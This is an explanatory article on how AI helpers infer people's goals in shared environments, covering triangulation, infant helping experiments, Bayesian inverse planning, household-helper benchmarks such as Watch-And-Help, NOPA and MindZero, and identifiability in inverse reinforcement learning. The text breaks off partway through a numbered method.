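# Inferring human intentions from interaction in a shared environment

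## What it means to infer an intention, and what a shared environment provides

Inferring a person's intentions means working out what they are trying to bring about from their actions and the circumstances. People do this all day, mostly without noticing. Researchers in robotics, AI and cognitive science want machines to do it too, since an assistant that needs instructions for every step saves little work, and one that guesses wrong can do harm. A promising place to attempt it is a *shared environment*, a physical, simulated or digital setting that a person and an AI agent both at least partly observe and both change by acting. An AI agent that tries to infer what the person wants there and help them achieve it is a *helper*.

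Early in the evening, a woman opens a kitchen cupboard, takes down two plates, puts them on the counter and reaches up for a third. The shelf above holds the best china, which her grandmother left her. A household robot is waiting beside the dining table. It can fetch things, open drawers, speak or stay where it is, and it has to decide whether to help and how.

### Next action, task goal, wider purpose

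The woman's *next action* is the easiest to guess, since she will probably take the third plate. Her *task goal* is what she is trying to achieve in the current task, such as a table set for three. Her *wider purpose* covers the reasons behind that goal and the limits on how anyone may reach it. For example, she wants a pleasant dinner and does not want the best china on the table.

A robot could correctly predict that she will pick up a third plate without identifying whether she is laying the table, wiping down the shelf or packing to move house. It could also identify the task goal correctly but lay three places with her grandmother's china when she would not want it used. Success at one level is therefore weak evidence of success at the level above it, and anyone who claims that a machine "understands what people want" should specify which level was tested.

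An intention also differs from a preference. The woman may prefer eating in the garden to eating indoors, but she doesn't intend to eat there because it is raining. The philosopher Donald Davidson (2001), in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, observed that intending to do something depends on believing that one can do it. A person can prefer something without believing it is possible. This matters for a helper because behaviour mostly reveals preferences among the options a person thinks she has, so the robot can learn very little about the woman's preference for the garden from what she does on a wet evening.

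Researchers usually describe a scene like this with four terms. A *state* is a description of everything relevant at one moment, such as where each plate is, which doors are open, and where the woman and the robot are. An *action* is something either of them can do in a state, and it usually leads to a new state. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a | s) for action a in state s. If the woman takes another plate on nine out of ten evenings when two are already on the counter, then π(take a plate | two plates on the counter) = 0.9. A *reward* is a numerical score for a state or an action, and a *reward function* assigns these scores to all states or actions to represent what a person wants. A modeller might give the table set for three a score of 10 and a broken heirloom a score of −100.

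The numbers in a reward function are a modelling device, closer to preferences than to intentions. A reward function ranks outcomes but contains no plans or beliefs. If two people score every outcome identically but only one has heard that a guest has cancelled, that person will take down two plates and the other will take down three. To infer an intention from a reward function, a helper also needs to know what the person believes and what she has decided to do.

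The robot sees at least some states and actions, but it has to infer rewards, beliefs and purposes. *Trust and Cooperation* explains that this is possible because agents take actions in particular situations to pursue goals, so knowing any two of the action, situation and goal gives some information about the third. The goal may still be uncertain, since three plates on a counter fit several goals. The robot can also use a known goal to infer a belief. If it already knows that the woman is laying the table and she opens the broom cupboard, it can infer that she believes the plates are in there. Working back from actions to the goal that would make them sensible is called *inverse planning*, and it has its own body of mathematics.

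### What the kitchen offers that a library does not

A system trained only on text can learn a lot about dinner parties, such as that forks usually go on the left and that people are touchy about heirlooms. But it has no information about how many guests are coming tonight, or which plates in this cupboard the woman would hate to see chipped.

Being in the kitchen gives the robot objects that both it and the woman can pick out. If she says "not those" while looking at the upper shelf, the robot can tell what she means, which it couldn't do from the words alone. The robot also sees the results of her actions and whether she lets them stand. If she takes down four plates, pauses and puts one back, that correction is evidence of what she intends, and a written account such as "she set the table for three" would leave it out.

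The robot can also act to get evidence on a question it chooses about the woman's intentions. It can put three forks on the table and see whether she leaves them, moves them, or puts them back in the drawer and reaches for the chopsticks. The environment is still not fully shared. The woman may get a message on her phone that a fourth guest is on the way, and the robot will not see it.

### Davidson's triangulation

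Philosophers have long asked whether such exchanges can determine what another creature has in mind, and Davidson gave an unusually strong answer. He started from a puzzle about learning. A child who happens to babble something like "table" near a table is rewarded, and soon says "table" whenever one is nearby. The child may be responding to the table or to the stimulation of its own nerve endings. The stimulation is arguably the better candidate, because it produces the response every time, while the table does so only in favourable conditions. Studying the child alone will not decide between them.

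Davidson added a second creature. The child finds tables similar to one another. An adult standing nearby does too, and also finds the child's utterances of "table" similar. If we draw one line from the child towards whatever prompts its response, another from the adult towards whatever prompts the adult's, and a third between child and adult, the first two meet at the table, which is the common cause of both responses. Davidson called this *triangulation*. He held that without a second creature responding to the first, there is no answer to the question of what the first is responding to, so he saw triangulation as more than a way of checking a guess. He also thought it insufficient by itself. Each party has to react to the other's reactions, and a speaker needs beliefs and intentions, which he did not try to build out of simple conditioning.

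Even if all of this is right, triangulation concerns only what a thought or a word is *about*. It might establish that the woman's "those" refers to the china and not to the shelf or the colour blue, but it would not establish why she wants the china left alone, or whether she is laying a table or filling a packing case.

Kirk Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, doubts that triangulation settles even the reference. If two people watching the television news make the same exclamation, the picture on the screen is a common cause of their responses, but so are the signal that produced the picture, the studio that sent the signal, and the event the studio was reporting. Adding a second observer therefore still leaves many common causes. Ludwig argues that people choose among them by relying on what they themselves find salient and assuming that the other person finds the same things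 salient. This empirical assumption is well grounded for members of one's own species but not guaranteed for anyone else. Davidson came close to granting the point, since he held that teaching works only if what child and teacher naturally group together is "much alike".

Ludwig also questions whether a creature needs a second party to grasp that it has made a mistake. Someone who mistakes a withered tree on a hillside for a man, then walks closer and sees the tree, has discovered the error alone. So has a robot that expected a packing case and then watches the woman fold napkins. This leaves two doubts, that interaction may be less necessary than Davidson thought and that it may work only between parties who already classify things in roughly the same way.

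### Infants who help without being asked

Human infants are the best evidence that intentions can be inferred with very little language. *Situated psychology as triangulated* (Christensen, 2025) adopts the philosopher John McDowell's complaint that Davidson wrote as if both people in the triangle were competent thinkers. It draws on the developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello for the early development that Davidson left out. On Tomasello's account, infants younger than about nine months mostly ignore nearby people when busy with an object, and mostly ignore objects when busy with a person. At around nine months, they start to follow an adult's gaze, to play with an adult and an object together, and to copy what adults do with things.

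By 18 months they can put this to use. Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, presented 24 infants of that age with ten situations in which a man they had just met ran into difficulty. Every task had a matched control in which the basic situation was the same but nothing suggested that the man had a problem. Four of the pairs went like this:

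| Task | The man has a problem | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | He drops a marker by accident and reaches for it in vain | He throws the marker on the floor on purpose |
| Cabinet | He wants to put magazines into a cabinet and bumps into its closed doors | He bumps into the doors while trying to lift the magazines onto the cabinet |
| Book | A book slips off as he tries to add it to a stack | He places the book beside the stack |
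| Flap | A spoon falls through a hole in a box; he gropes for it there, unaware of a flap in the side | He throws the spoon into the box on purpose |

Each infant went through all ten tasks, five with the problem and five as controls, so every task compared 12 infants with 12 others. The cabinet task shows why the controls matter. Both versions have the same doors and a bump against them, but only in the problem version is the man trying to get the magazines inside. An infant who just liked opening doors, or who reacted to the bump, would have opened them equally often in both. The infants opened them significantly more often in the problem version.

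Infants helped more often than in the control condition in six of the ten tasks, including at least one from each of four kinds of difficulty (objects out of reach, obstacles, results that went wrong, mistaken methods). Of the 24 infants, 22 helped at least once. For the first ten seconds the man looked only at the object. He then began glancing at the infant as well, and after 20 seconds he named the problem aloud ("My marker!"). Infants who helped did so after 5.2 seconds on average, and 84% of the helping occurred in the first ten seconds, before any eye contact or speech. The man never asked for help and gave no reward or praise.

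This tests whether infants can infer small task goals. They didn't need to know why the man wanted his magazines put away. He was a real person following a script, so the experimenters knew what his goal was. The four tasks without a reliable difference are hard to interpret, because helping requires both understanding the goal and wanting to help, and an infant who doesn't help may lack either. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, a review, reports similar unasked helping among infants in Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru, at somewhat different rates.

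Warneken and Tomasello gave similar tasks to three young chimpanzees that humans had raised. All three helped reliably when the human was reaching for something, but none did so reliably when the problem was an obstacle, a wrong result or a wrong method. An outstretched arm makes the goal fairly obvious, which may explain the difference. Later work made this contrast less clear. In *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* (Warneken, Hare and colleagues, 2007), chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar human as much as infants did, with or without a reward. In another of those experiments, described on the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Study videos* page, one chimpanzee released a chain that was blocking a door another was struggling to open, which a reaching arm cannot explain.

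Tomasello himself thinks that reading intentions is only part of what people do. In *Understanding and sharing intentions*, Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) argue that the crucial difference between humans and other species is *shared intentionality*, the ability to take part in collaborative activities with shared goals and intentions. They argue that this requires both skill at reading others and a motivation to share psychological states with them. *Meaning as mentalization* compares having a joint goal to walking somewhere together, rather than happening to head for the same place. A robot that silently predicts that the woman will need forks and fetches them is like someone who happens to be heading for the same place as her. If she leaves the cutlery to the robot because she knows that it knows they are laying the table, the two are closer to walking together, and she has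 a reason to make her own actions easy to follow.

### Bodies, needs and motives

It is hard to generalize from infants to machines because an infant has so much in common with the adult it helps. It has had its arms full, and it has dropped things and wanted them back. In *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation*, infants handed an adult attractive food that they had reason to want for themselves. The experiments don't show whether the infants used their own appetite to judge what the adult wanted, but they had one to use. A robot has never been hungry, or fond of a grandmother's plate. This extends Ludwig's point about salience from what creatures notice to what they care about.

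AI systems are not human, but they learn from an enormous quantity of human writing and pictures, much of it about things like hunger and family. There is also some evidence that experience can replace part of what belonging to the same species provides. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory* (Sauciuc and Persson, 2023), an openly selective review that opposes Tomasello's theory, reports that apes exposed to more human communication while growing up are better at following a pointing finger, and that other apes can learn to do so after about a dozen exposures. But apes, like humans, have hands and appetites, so this evidence applies only partly to machines. Learning from human writing and pictures also may not give a system human habits of attention. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions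 in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) reports that leading vision-language models playing reference games with themselves diverge from human patterns on most measures of grounding.

The infant experiments show that infants can infer simple task goals from a few seconds of behaviour, but they leave open how much of that ability depends on being human. Answering that question requires a test with a record of what the person wants that is independent of the helper's guess. A *simulated partner*, a program that stands in for the person, makes this record easy to obtain because a programmer wrote the goal. It also removes much of what makes people hard to read, so results with programs and results with real people need to be reported separately.

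Under those conditions, the benefit of interaction can be measured by comparing two helpers with the same background knowledge, where only one can watch a person act, see what follows and act in reply. The comparison would measure how much more often that helper identifies the person's next action, task goal or wider purpose, and whether it still does so when two people make nearly the same movements but want different things, as in the cabinet example.

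## Inferring a goal from observed actions

The robot beside the dining table has seen the woman put two plates on the counter and reach for a third. It can use *Bayesian inverse planning* to estimate her task goal from these actions in four steps. First, it lists the goals she might have. For each goal, it works out how likely a person with that goal would be to do what she just did (the *likelihood*). It then multiplies the likelihood by how plausible the goal was beforehand (the *prior*). Finally, it divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 1 (*normalization*).

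For a goal g, observed actions a and a situation s, Bayes' rule gives:

P(g | a, s) = P(a | g, s) × P(g | s) / Σ [P(a | g′, s) × P(g′ | s)]

The sum runs over every goal g′ on the list. The left-hand side, the *posterior*, is the robot's updated estimate.

### A third plate

Suppose the list holds only dinner for two and dinner for three. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The woman usually eats with one other person, so the robot starts with probabilities of 0.6 for two and 0.4 for three. She needs a second plate in either case, so the likelihood of her taking one is 0.9 under both goals. Multiplying each starting probability by 0.9 gives 0.54 and 0.36, and dividing each by their sum, 0.90, gives 0.6 and 0.4 again. The robot therefore learns nothing about the number of guests from seeing her take a second plate.

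The third plate is more informative because someone laying the table for two would rarely take a third, whether by mistake or to serve the bread on.

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of taking a third plate | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner for two | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Dinner for three | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.89 |

Only the ratio of the likelihoods matters, here 12 to 1. If both were ten times smaller, the posterior would be the same.

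The robot can now predict her next action by averaging over the goals. If she would fetch a third fork with probability 0.9 when laying for three and 0.1 when laying for two, the overall probability is 0.89 × 0.9 + 0.11 × 0.1, or about 0.81, so the robot could reasonably fetch that fork for her.

But the robot can only infer a goal that is on its list. Suppose she is packing to move house, which isn't on the list, and she takes down a fourth, fifth and sixth plate. Neither dinner explains this well, but normalizing still makes the two estimates add up to 1, so the robot may stay confident that she is expecting company. The only sign of trouble is that both products were tiny before the robot divided them by their sum.

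### The rationality parameter

The likelihoods have to come from somewhere. Inverse planning gets them by working out how a sensible person would pursue each goal, while allowing for people who do not always act sensibly. The usual assumption is that the person is *Boltzmann-rational*, choosing better actions with exponentially higher probability, but not always the best one:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β × Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′, g))

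Here Q(s, a, g) is the value of action a in state s to a person with goal g, for example the negative of the number of steps she will need to reach g if she starts with a. The sum is over every action a′ available to her. The *rationality parameter* β sets how strongly these values influence her choice. At β = 0 she acts at random, and as β grows she takes the best action more reliably.

Suppose the kitchen has two doors. The left one saves her two steps if she is heading for the dining table, and the right one saves her two steps if she is heading for a removal van. At β = 0.5 she takes the shorter way 73% of the time, so seeing her go left multiplies the odds that she is laying the table rather than packing by 2.7. At β = 2 she takes it 98% of the time, and the same observation multiplies the odds by 55. A robot that sets β too high will be nearly certain of her goal after one step, so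 one absent-minded step will mislead it badly. If it sets β too low, she may finish laying the table before it has inferred her goal. A helper can also learn how people act from recordings instead of assuming a formula.

The candidates on the list can also be reward functions. In *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), the helper infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, assuming that the person is pursuing it. A reward function can express how much the woman would mind a chipped heirloom compared with a late dinner, so it comes closer to her wider purpose than a goal like "a table set for three". However, different reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well, so parts of hers may be unidentifiable, meaning that the helper could not determine them however long it watched her.

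### How closely the model matches human judgment

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed this kind of inference as an account of how people understand one another in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005). In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), they measured how well this account fits people's judgments. They showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three possible destinations, marked A, B and C. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each destination was.

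In some mazes, a wall in the dot's path had a gap that offered a short cut towards B. When the dot went around the wall instead, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B to be its goal, even when its latest moves were equally consistent with both. A dot heading for B would have used the gap. To infer this, an observer has to compare the dot's path with the one a sensible traveller would have taken to B.

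Baker and colleagues compared three versions of inverse planning with a simple rule based only on the direction of the dot's last move. The first version assumes a single fixed goal, the second allows the goal to change along the way, and the third allows a stop before the final destination. They ran two further experiments. In one, 16 people saw a longer stretch of the route and judged where the dot had been heading at an earlier point. In the other, 23 people watched complete routes and predicted which way the dot would go from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model and the human judgments, where 1 is a perfect match.

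| Model | Destination, judged during the route | Destination, judged afterwards | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest direction only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best version of inverse planning scores at least 0.95 in every experiment, but the latest-direction rule scores 0.96 in the first one, because the dot's current direction reveals its destination on most routes. The rule's large errors all occur in mazes with a gap in the wall.

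No single version of the model matched people best in every experiment. The version that let the goal change worked best for judging destinations, and the one that allowed a stop worked best for predicting new routes. In each experiment, the version that matched people best also best explained the dot's movements, and Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose whichever kind of goal best explains what they are watching. The best-fitting β varied from 0.5 to 5, so a robot in a kitchen could not simply copy one value from these experiments.

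These correlations measure agreement with human observers, not how often anyone named the correct destination. The traveller was an animated dot, and the experiments tested a very simple task goal and the route to it. Letters on the screen marked the candidate destinations. The models also assumed that the dot knew the whole layout of the maze, so they could not explain why the woman looked for plates in the broom cupboard. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to social goals, such as helping or hindering someone who is trying to open a box.

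### Watching a chore, then helping with it

*Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2020) moved the problem into simulated apartments, where there are far more possible goals than in a maze with three letters. A helper, Bob, watches a simulated partner, Alice, complete a chore once, infers her goal, and then helps her achieve the same goal in a different apartment. The goal is a list of objects and places, such as two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table. Any object of the right kind counts, so Bob would get full marks even if he set the table with heirloom china. The test therefore covers the task goal but not the wider purpose behind it.

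Bob inferred Alice's goal with a neural network rather than inverse planning. Puig and colleagues trained the network on 1,011 tasks, each labeled with the correct goal, and then tested it on new combinations of objects. Of the items it named, 85% belonged to Alice's goal, and it found 96% of the items that did. When it saw only the last moment of the demonstration, those figures were 79% and 75%, so much of the goal can be inferred from the final state alone. They fell to 68% and 64% when Alice combined two kinds of chore, such as putting away groceries and washing dishes.

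Helping also requires Bob to act on his guess. *Speedup* is the time a task takes the person alone, divided by the time it takes with the helper, minus 1. A chore that takes 60 steps alone and 50 with help has a speedup of 20%. On the combined chores, the best version of Bob produced an average speedup of 21%, but he and Alice finished within the time limit in 88.6% of attempts, compared with 95.4% when she worked alone.

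A helper that is badly mistaken about the goal is worse than no helper. When Puig and colleagues gave Bob, the helper, a random goal, it conflicted with the simulated Alice's goal in 40% of the episodes, and he often undid what she had just done. They then put 12 real people in Alice's place for 90 trials. The helpers ranked in the same order, but the people coped better than Alice with the helper that had a random goal. They noticed the conflict and switched to another part of the chore, while Alice could keep competing with Bob over the same objects indefinitely.

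### Inferring the goal while helping

Bob watches a demonstration of the whole chore before he has to help, but the robot in the kitchen has to start helping while the woman is still laying the table. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) removed the demonstration, so the helper had to infer the goal while assisting. Its test, Online Watch-And-Help, has 661 possible goals across five kinds of chore.

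Running a planner on all 661 goals at every step would be slow, so NOPA uses a neural network to propose 20 goals that fit how the apartment has changed so far. For each goal, a planner predicts what the partner would do over the next 15 steps, and NOPA discards the goal if the partner departs from that plan. When no goals remain or the 15 steps end, the network proposes another 20. This is a crude form of inverse planning because one action that doesn't fit the plan eliminates a goal, whereas Bayes' rule would only make it less likely. One odd step by the partner can therefore remove the correct goal until the network proposes it again.

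NOPA then looks for a useful action before the goal is certain. It considers small subgoals, such as getting one more plate onto the table, and counts how many of the surviving predictions include each one to estimate the probability that it is needed. It multiplies that probability by the number of steps the partner would save, then subtracts penalties for the helper's own effort and for disturbing the apartment. If it is clear that the partner needs plates but not which table they should go on, the helper can hand them to the partner.

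In one episode, the partner was laying a kitchen table for three. At step 2 she walked towards the dishwasher, and NOPA dropped the goals involving the nearby apples and salmon, which were not in the dishwasher. At step 8 she picked up a fork. NOPA then assigned a high probability to her laying a table for at least one person, and at the next step the helper set off to get a plate. When she turned towards the kitchen table at step 10, NOPA inferred that she was laying that table. It took longer to infer the number of diners, as in the plates example.

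NOPA gave a larger speedup than every other helper that was not told the goal, including one that acted only on the most probable goal and one that did not infer the goal at all. Removing the inverse planning reduced the speedup substantially. A helper that knew the true goal reached a speedup of 129%, which shows how much knowing the partner's goal can help in this environment. Most of these tests used a simulated partner. In 40 trials with ten real people, NOPA again outperformed two simpler helpers, and its speedup did not differ significantly from its speedup with the simulated partner. That is encouraging, though the comparison covered only ten tasks.

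### MindZero: training a language model to explain actions

NOPA's network learned from simulated episodes in which the researchers knew the goal, which they usually would not in a real home. Language models can propose goals without such training. ThoughtTracing uses a language model to maintain several hypotheses about a person's mind and update them as the person acts. AutoToM uses one to automatically build and run something close to inverse planning. Both do this extra work each time they need an answer, which may take more time than a helper has.

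Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, moved that work into training. Their language model sees what a person has done so far and writes down several possible goals with a probability q for each. Nobody tells it the true goal. It receives a reward according to how well its answer explains the person's actions:

reward = Σ q × [log P(actions | goal) + log P(goal)] − Σ q × log q

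The bracket contains the likelihood and the prior from Bayes' rule. The last term, the *entropy bonus*, is larger when the model keeps more than one possibility open. If the model covers the right goals, the total is highest when it reports the posterior that Bayes' rule gives. With the invented numbers for the third plate and natural logarithms, the correct posterior of 0.11 and 0.89 gives −1.31, complete certainty that there will be three diners gives −1.43, and an even split gives −1.77.

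MindZero still needs a source for the likelihoods. In a simple grid world, Zhang and colleagues used a planner. In the household, they used a much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, to judge both how well a goal explained the actions and how plausible the goal was to begin with. Without the plausibility judgment, the model being trained could earn rewards by proposing a goal that includes every object in the kitchen, because such a goal makes almost any action look sensible. MindZero therefore needs no record of what people wanted, but in the household it depends on another model's assumptions about how people behave.

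In the grid world, a simulated partner wanted to put two of eight coloured objects next to each other, and the helper had to work out which two. The household test was again Online Watch-And-Help. Twelve students then did four of its chores themselves through a computer interface. The table shows the speedups before and after training for the smallest model tested in the grid world and for a text model of similar size in the household. It also includes two large commercial models.

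| Model inferring the goal | Grid world, simulated partner | Household, simulated partner | Household, real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (4 billion parameters) | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| The same, trained with MindZero | 23.0% | 19.1% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 9.4% | not tested |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.0% | 17.7% | 23.4% |

A slightly larger Qwen model reached 24.5% in the grid world after the same training. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, though capable models, scored zero. Zhang and colleagues explain that the models' guesses kept changing, so the helper kept changing direction and never picked up an object before the task ended.

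The grid-world comparison was not quite even. Only MindZero's instructions included the fact that the partner always fetches the nearer object first. Zhang and colleagues also ran the large models without extended reasoning, because the helper had to decide in real time, and neither model is still its developer's newest. So although the zeros are good evidence that a capable model can fail at this task, they are a poor guide to what current models can do. The test also had only 20 episodes, and the simulated partner planned her moves much as the training assumed people do, apart from a 15% chance of making a random move.

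The gap between MindZero's 19.1% and Gemini-3-Flash's 17.7% comes from 16 household episodes and is too small to show that either is better. Training made a much clearer difference, lifting the small model from 2.3% to above the 12.3% that Qwen3-235B, which judged its answers, achieved as a helper. Perhaps it is easier to recognize a goal that explains someone's behaviour than to come up with one. NOPA's speedups are not comparable with these results, because Zhang and colleagues used a different set-up in which the helper could not see the whole apartment.

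Zhang and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Without the prior, the household speedup fell from 19.1% to 17.0%. It fell to 10.3% when the model was limited to one goal hypothesis, and to 5.2% without the entropy bonus. A helper with several hypotheses can fetch forks, which the woman needs for either two or three guests, without yet committing to a number of guests, as a helper with only one hypothesis must.

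In the study with real people, the difference between MindZero's 19.7% and Gemini-3-Flash's 23.4% was not statistically significant, but this doesn't establish that the two are equally good. Their standard errors, 6.3 and 6.4 percentage points, match the spread of four task averages, so the comparison rests on very little data. A small model trained only on simulated people helped real people on all four tasks, with speedups from 8% to 38%, while the same model without that training slowed them down on two. As in the earlier household tests, success meant inferring which objects should go where, and nothing tested whether the helper understood why.

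### Why answering questions is a weaker test than helping

Much of the research on whether machines can infer people's goals and beliefs tests them with questions. MMToM-QA, for example, describes someone looking for an object at home and asks about her goal or beliefs. In one question, Mary wants a dish bowl and walks from the bedroom to the kitchen, and the model has to choose between "she thinks the bowl is in the kitchen" and "she thinks it is not".

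AutoToM with Gemini-3-Flash answered 80.2% of the MMToM-QA questions correctly, the best result Zhang and colleagues report. With the same small Qwen model, MindZero scored 72.7%, AutoToM 54.7% and ThoughtTracing 54.5%, and MindZero used less than a tenth of the computation of either of the others. Zhang and colleagues considered AutoToM and ThoughtTracing too slow to test as helpers.

Speed is only part of the difference. Gemini-3-Flash answered 68.0% of the questions about the grid world correctly but produced no speedup there. The questions offered two answers, so guessing would score 50%, while a helper has to find the right pair of objects among 28 at every step. If a model picks the right one of two answers 68% of the time and its mistakes are independent from one step to the next, it will change its answer at about 44% of steps. A test that asks each question once doesn't reveal this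 instability, but it would make a robot carrying a plate turn around repeatedly.

A helper also has to decide when to act on its guess. If the robot waits until the woman has laid the whole table, it will know exactly how many guests are coming but won't have helped. If it acts after the first plate, it may lay the wrong number of places and have to clear them away. Answering a test question doesn't involve this tradeoff, because the examiner chooses when to ask it and a wrong answer leaves nothing to clear up.

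The household results show the same gap. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash scored 65.0% and 67.2% on the questions, but Gemini-3-Flash gave nearly twice the speedup. Of the three small models that Zhang and colleagues trained for the household, Llama-3.2-3B scored highest on the questions (77.8%) but gave the smallest speedup (4.3%). They blame the small speedup on an extra round of training that used mediocre examples from another model. Llama-3.2-3B needed this round before it could write its guesses in the required format.

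## What observation leaves open, and what interaction can settle

In the household tests, a helper had to find the right goal among a few hundred candidates, each a list of objects and places. Inverse reinforcement learning is harder because the candidates are all possible reward functions, which assign a score to every state, and watching alone may not be enough to identify every part of the right one. But a helper that can change things in the house can also see what the person it is helping does in different circumstances.

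### A reward of zero explains everything

In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which reward functions are consistent with the behaviour of a perfectly rational person. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, adapt their condition to a person with a helper. A reward function R fits a policy π if, for every action b that the person could take instead,

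(P_π − P_b)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward for each state. P_π contains the probabilities of moving between states when she follows her policy, and P_b contains the corresponding probabilities when she takes action b. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the *value* of each state, which is the total discounted reward she can expect from there on. So the condition requires her usual action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to.

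If every state has the same score, zero or otherwise, the left-hand side is zero whatever she does, and the condition always holds. To a woman who wants nothing, laying the table is as good as any other action. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function that makes her behaviour look better than the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the zero reward, but it only breaks ties and adds no evidence about what she wants.

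Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every score or adding 5 to all of them never changes which plan is best. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind *representational* unidentifiability and regard it as superficial. They call the rest *experimental*, because it arises when the helper has seen the person act only in limited circumstances.

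Experimental unidentifiability can be serious. Suppose the woman moves between the kitchen and the dining room, and that wherever she is, she chooses the dining room for her next step 80% of the time. Suppose also that she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and that γ = 0.5. Both of the following invented reward functions produce exactly this behaviour:

| What she does | Reward function A | Reward function B |
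|---|---|---|
| In the kitchen, sets off for the dining room | −2.2 | 3.8 |
| In the kitchen, stays | −1.6 | 0.4 |
| In the dining room, stays | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| In the dining room, sets off for the kitchen | 2.4 | −3.6 |

Under A, everything she does in the dining room scores higher than anything she does in the kitchen, and she puts up with leaving the kitchen for what awaits her there. Under B, everything she does in the kitchen scores higher, but she gets so much from setting off that she goes anyway. A robot placing a comfortable chair where she would most enjoy it would choose a different room in each case.

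Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed how to construct all such alternatives. They model the person with a version of the Boltzmann rule and assume that the helper knows her policy exactly. The helper can then choose any value v(s) it likes for each state, and exactly one reward function will fit:

f(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state)

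Reward function A comes from setting v to 0 in the kitchen and 4 in the dining room, and B comes from swapping those values. This freedom exists because a reward function for n states and k actions has n × k numbers, while the policy supplies only n × (k − 1). The probabilities in each state have to add up to 1, so n numbers remain free. Her behaviour shows how good an action is overall, but not how much of that is immediate and how much comes later.

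### Lock the door and watch again

The robot can separate A from B by locking the door between the two rooms and letting her know. Whatever she does now, she stays where she is, so the future is the same either way and only the immediate scores matter. In the kitchen, she would still try the door 35% of the time under A and 97% of the time under B. (The model gives her the score for the attempt, even if the door doesn't open.)

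Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this. If someone acts on the same reward function in two sufficiently different environments, her two policies determine that function up to an added constant. Two different discount factors can also be enough. The two environments must be *value-distinguishing*, which rules out pairs in which a change in the assumed values could explain both policies at once. The open and locked doors meet this requirement.

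However, the helper has to know both policies, how each environment works, and β. If the environments differ only slightly, small errors in estimating her behaviour can become large errors in the inferred reward. Knowing β also lets the helper recover the size of the rewards, since it can treat frequent slips as a sign that little is at stake. Without β, it can't tell low stakes from carelessness, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves her behaviour unchanged.

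A deadline can substitute for a second environment. If the guests arrive at eight, the woman's actions at five to eight mostly reflect immediate rewards, while at six she still has time to act for later ones. Cao and colleagues showed that this difference can be enough to infer her rewards when they don't change over time and the robot already knows how much she values each way the evening might end. Without chance events, it is then enough that she can stay in her starting state and has time to reach every state with at least one step to spare. The robot would still need to see many evenings to learn her policy at each moment.

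Amin and Singh asked how many environments a helper would need to infer a person's reward function if it could choose the environments. For a reward function over d states and a permitted error of ε, the number grows in proportion to log(d/ε), so doubling the number of states adds a fixed number of environments. They also gave a simpler method that repeatedly chooses an environment in which the person's behaviour should rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. In a maze, this method significantly outperformed methods that used behaviour from only one environment.

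Acting alongside a person does not automatically let a robot identify her reward. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the best-known assistance game, in which the person can deliberately show the robot what she wants, still used a single environment and so left the reward unidentifiable. To identify it, the robot has to change the conditions in which she makes her choices, though a household robot cannot keep rebuilding the house to do so.

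### The helper as a maze designer

Kleine Büning and colleagues found a way for a helper to do this in an ordinary shared environment. At the start of each episode, the helper commits to a policy, such as which doors it will unlock and when, and the person sees the policy and plans around it. The policy is effectively part of her environment, so by changing it, the helper can test how she acts in a different environment. The researchers call this *interactive inverse reinforcement learning*.

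In one illustration, a person heads for the top right corner in three different mazes, and standard methods infer a different pattern of rewards from each because her route depends partly on where the walls are. Similarly, if she takes a long detour past a window, she may like the view, or the direct route may be closed. The helper can find out by opening the direct route and seeing whether she still takes the detour.

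They proved that, in principle, one test can settle the matter. Their theorem has two assumptions:

- The person responds optimally to the helper's policy.
- The helper's policies can make her actions lead to any states with any probabilities.

There is then a helper policy for which the person has an optimal response that only the true reward function can explain, up to rescaling or adding a constant.

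The second assumption is very strong, as Kleine Büning and colleagues acknowledge. In the environment they construct for the proof, the action she takes sends her to any state with equal probability. They design the environment so that, under her true reward function, she is indifferent between her two actions in every state but one. Any other reward function would make her choice a mistake in at least one state. The proof only works if she breaks all those ties the same way, which a real person might not do.

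Designing this ideal test also requires knowing the true reward function, which is what the helper is trying to find. So the helper can use it to check a guess but not to produce one. Kleine Büning and colleagues therefore also developed a more practical method:

1. The helper keeps track of every reward function consistent with what it has seen.
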